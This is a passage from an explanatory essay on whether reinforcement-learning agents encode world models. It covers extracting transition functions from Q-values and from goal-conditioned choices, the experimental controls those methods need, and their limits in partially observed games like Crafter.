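Letcher and colleagues prove that, given enough goals, almost any set of Q-values yields a unique model, even if the values are wrong. Recovering a unique model is therefore no evidence of learning. Applying P-learning to an untrained network would be a direct control, but the main experiments don't include one. They also don't test shuffled Q-values or compare the recovered model with one that predicts no change. The closest comparison is a plot showing that the model's error fell as the agent improved during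 training.

A convincing set of controls would run P-learning on:

1. **An untrained network of the same design.** This measures how much accuracy comes from the extraction procedure and the smoothness of neural networks.
2. **The trained agent's Q-values, shuffled between goals.** This keeps the numbers realistic but breaks the link between each goal and its values.
3. **The trained agent, from several different starting guesses.** Predictions that change with the starting guess don't come from the agent.

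Researchers should then compare how well each model supports planning, as well as its error.

### Working out probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues recover the transition function without using the agent's value estimates. They need an agent that carries out complicated instructions well, and they use only the first action it chooses.

Suppose we want to know how likely attacking is to lead from Opening to Ahead in the three-state game, where the true probability is 0.7. A new game starts whenever one ends, so the agent can keep returning to Opening. We give it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

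- Attack now. Then, in ten further attacks from Opening, reach Ahead at most $k$ times.
- Defend now. Then, in ten further attacks from Opening, reach Ahead more than $k$ times.

The agent's first move commits it to one of these. A good agent picks the likelier one, so its choice depends on $k$:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
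| 5 | 15% | 85% | Defend |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Defend |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Attack |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Attack |

The switch at $k = 7$ shows that the median number of successes is 7. The algorithm subtracts a half from the median and divides by the 10 attempts, which gives an estimate of $6.5/10 = 0.65$. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

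The method also works for imperfect agents. Suppose the agent achieves every goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, for goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence. (Ten attempts make a goal of 21 steps, since each attempt takes two and the first move adds one.) Then the error satisfies

$$\big|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

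where $P$ on the right is the true probability. For a probability of 0.7 and an agent that is only half as successful as possible, the error is at most 0.065 when $n = 201$ and 0.02 when $n = 2{,}001$. An agent that often fails must therefore still encode accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough.

Rare events are an exception. With $n = 201$ and a perfect agent, the bound for an event with probability 0.01 is also about 0.01, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the requirement.

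The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next state. Suppose attacking and defending have identical effects. Always attacking is then an optimal way to reach Ahead on the next move, whether the chance of success is 10% or 90%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such agents can't be used to bound the transition probabilities.

Q-values would reveal much more about the same agent than its choices do, because they show how good each option is, not only which is better. If the agent's goals are single states, each worth a reward of 1, and it ignores everything after the next step, its Q-value for a goal is exactly the probability of reaching that state on the next step.

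Recovering the rules from choices rather than values also requires the agent to be competent at many more goals. Letcher and colleagues calculate that the theorem requires about $n$ goals for each combination of state, action and next state. A game with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, so with $n = 100$ the agent must be competent at about 200,000 goals. With exact Q-values, 20 goals would usually be enough.

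### An experiment with a model-based agent

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most five possible outcomes per action. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted probabilities were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth 600, the average error fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most.

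However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each built an explicit transition model from its experience and planned with it. The algorithm had no access to this model, so the experiment shows that one can work out an agent's model from its choices. It doesn't show that an agent without an explicit model acquires one.

Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If an action has five equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. The extraction error levelled off at almost exactly this figure as goals got longer.

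### Information contained and information used

The experimenter supplies much of the information P-learning needs: the possible states, the rewards, the discount factor and the agent's policy. In Reacher, the experimenter also specified that the game involves no chance. The Q-values provide the rest, and an algorithm outside the agent solves the equations. If the result is accurate and the controls rule out other sources, the agent's values determine the rules of the game.

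But the network may not represent those rules anywhere or use them to compute its values. Similarly, someone can memorise the number 8,633 without knowing its prime factors, 89 and 97, even though the number determines them.

Richens and colleagues reply that learning a sufficiently capable policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model, and Letcher and colleagues use the same phrase for Q-values across enough goals. On this view, nobody can train a general agent while avoiding the difficulty of learning how the environment works, because anyone who had the agent could compute the model from it. This holds even if the agent never uses a model.

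Richens and colleagues also see their method as having an advantage over probes, which may work out the facts they report rather than read them from the agent. Their algorithm needs no labels and receives only the agent's policy. This is a good reply for their method, but the objection applies more to P-learning, which trains its own model and depends on design choices such as predicting a small change.

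The informational sense suits questions about how hard it is to train a general agent, or whether an auditor could extract a usable model from one, but not predictions about what the agent will do. For example, the Reacher agent could only pursue positions. Its values contained enough information to reach a target speed, but doing so took a separate extraction step and a separate planner.

Researchers could test whether the agent uses a world model to compute its values by changing a rule. For example, they could make one of the arm's joints heavier, retrain the agent on two of its four goals, and then extract a model from its Q-values for the other two. If the network computes all its values from one shared representation of the arm, the extracted model should move towards the new rule. If the network learned each goal's values separately, the extracted model should still describe the old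 arm or get worse. The test would only work if two goals are enough to extract an accurate model.

### Why these methods don't cover a Crafter critic

P-learning doesn't apply to Naderi and colleagues' critic, which outputs only state values. The method based on choices doesn't help either, because the Crafter agent doesn't take goals as input, so it can't be given an either-or goal.

Adding Q-values wouldn't be enough, because the critic combines all rewards into one return. A version trained with a separate Q-value for each of Crafter's 22 achievements would, by the table above, determine the probabilities for actions with up to 23 known outcomes. But if five cows are in view and each can stay put or step in one of four directions, a single action has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible outcomes. Knowing that the cows move independently would reduce the number of unknowns, but the experimenter would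 have to supply that knowledge.

Partial observation causes a more basic problem. When the agent walks east, a column of the map that it couldn't see before comes into view. Two identical observations can therefore lead to different next observations, with probabilities that depend on where the agent has been, so there may be no fixed transition function between observations for P-learning to recover. Rewards cause the same problem because they depend on the record of achievements, which the observation doesn't include.

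Letcher and colleagues exclude partly observed environments from their results, and they haven't tested P-learning in very large finite games. Richens and colleagues' theorem has been extended to partly observed environments, but the extension still requires an agent that pursues many goals.

A fairer test in Crafter would need an agent that sees the full game state and learns Q-values for many goals. Even then, researchers would probably have to extract the rules for one small part of the game at a time, such as how the inventory changes when the agent mines the square in front of it. That part has little randomness and few possible outcomes, so a handful of goals might be enough.
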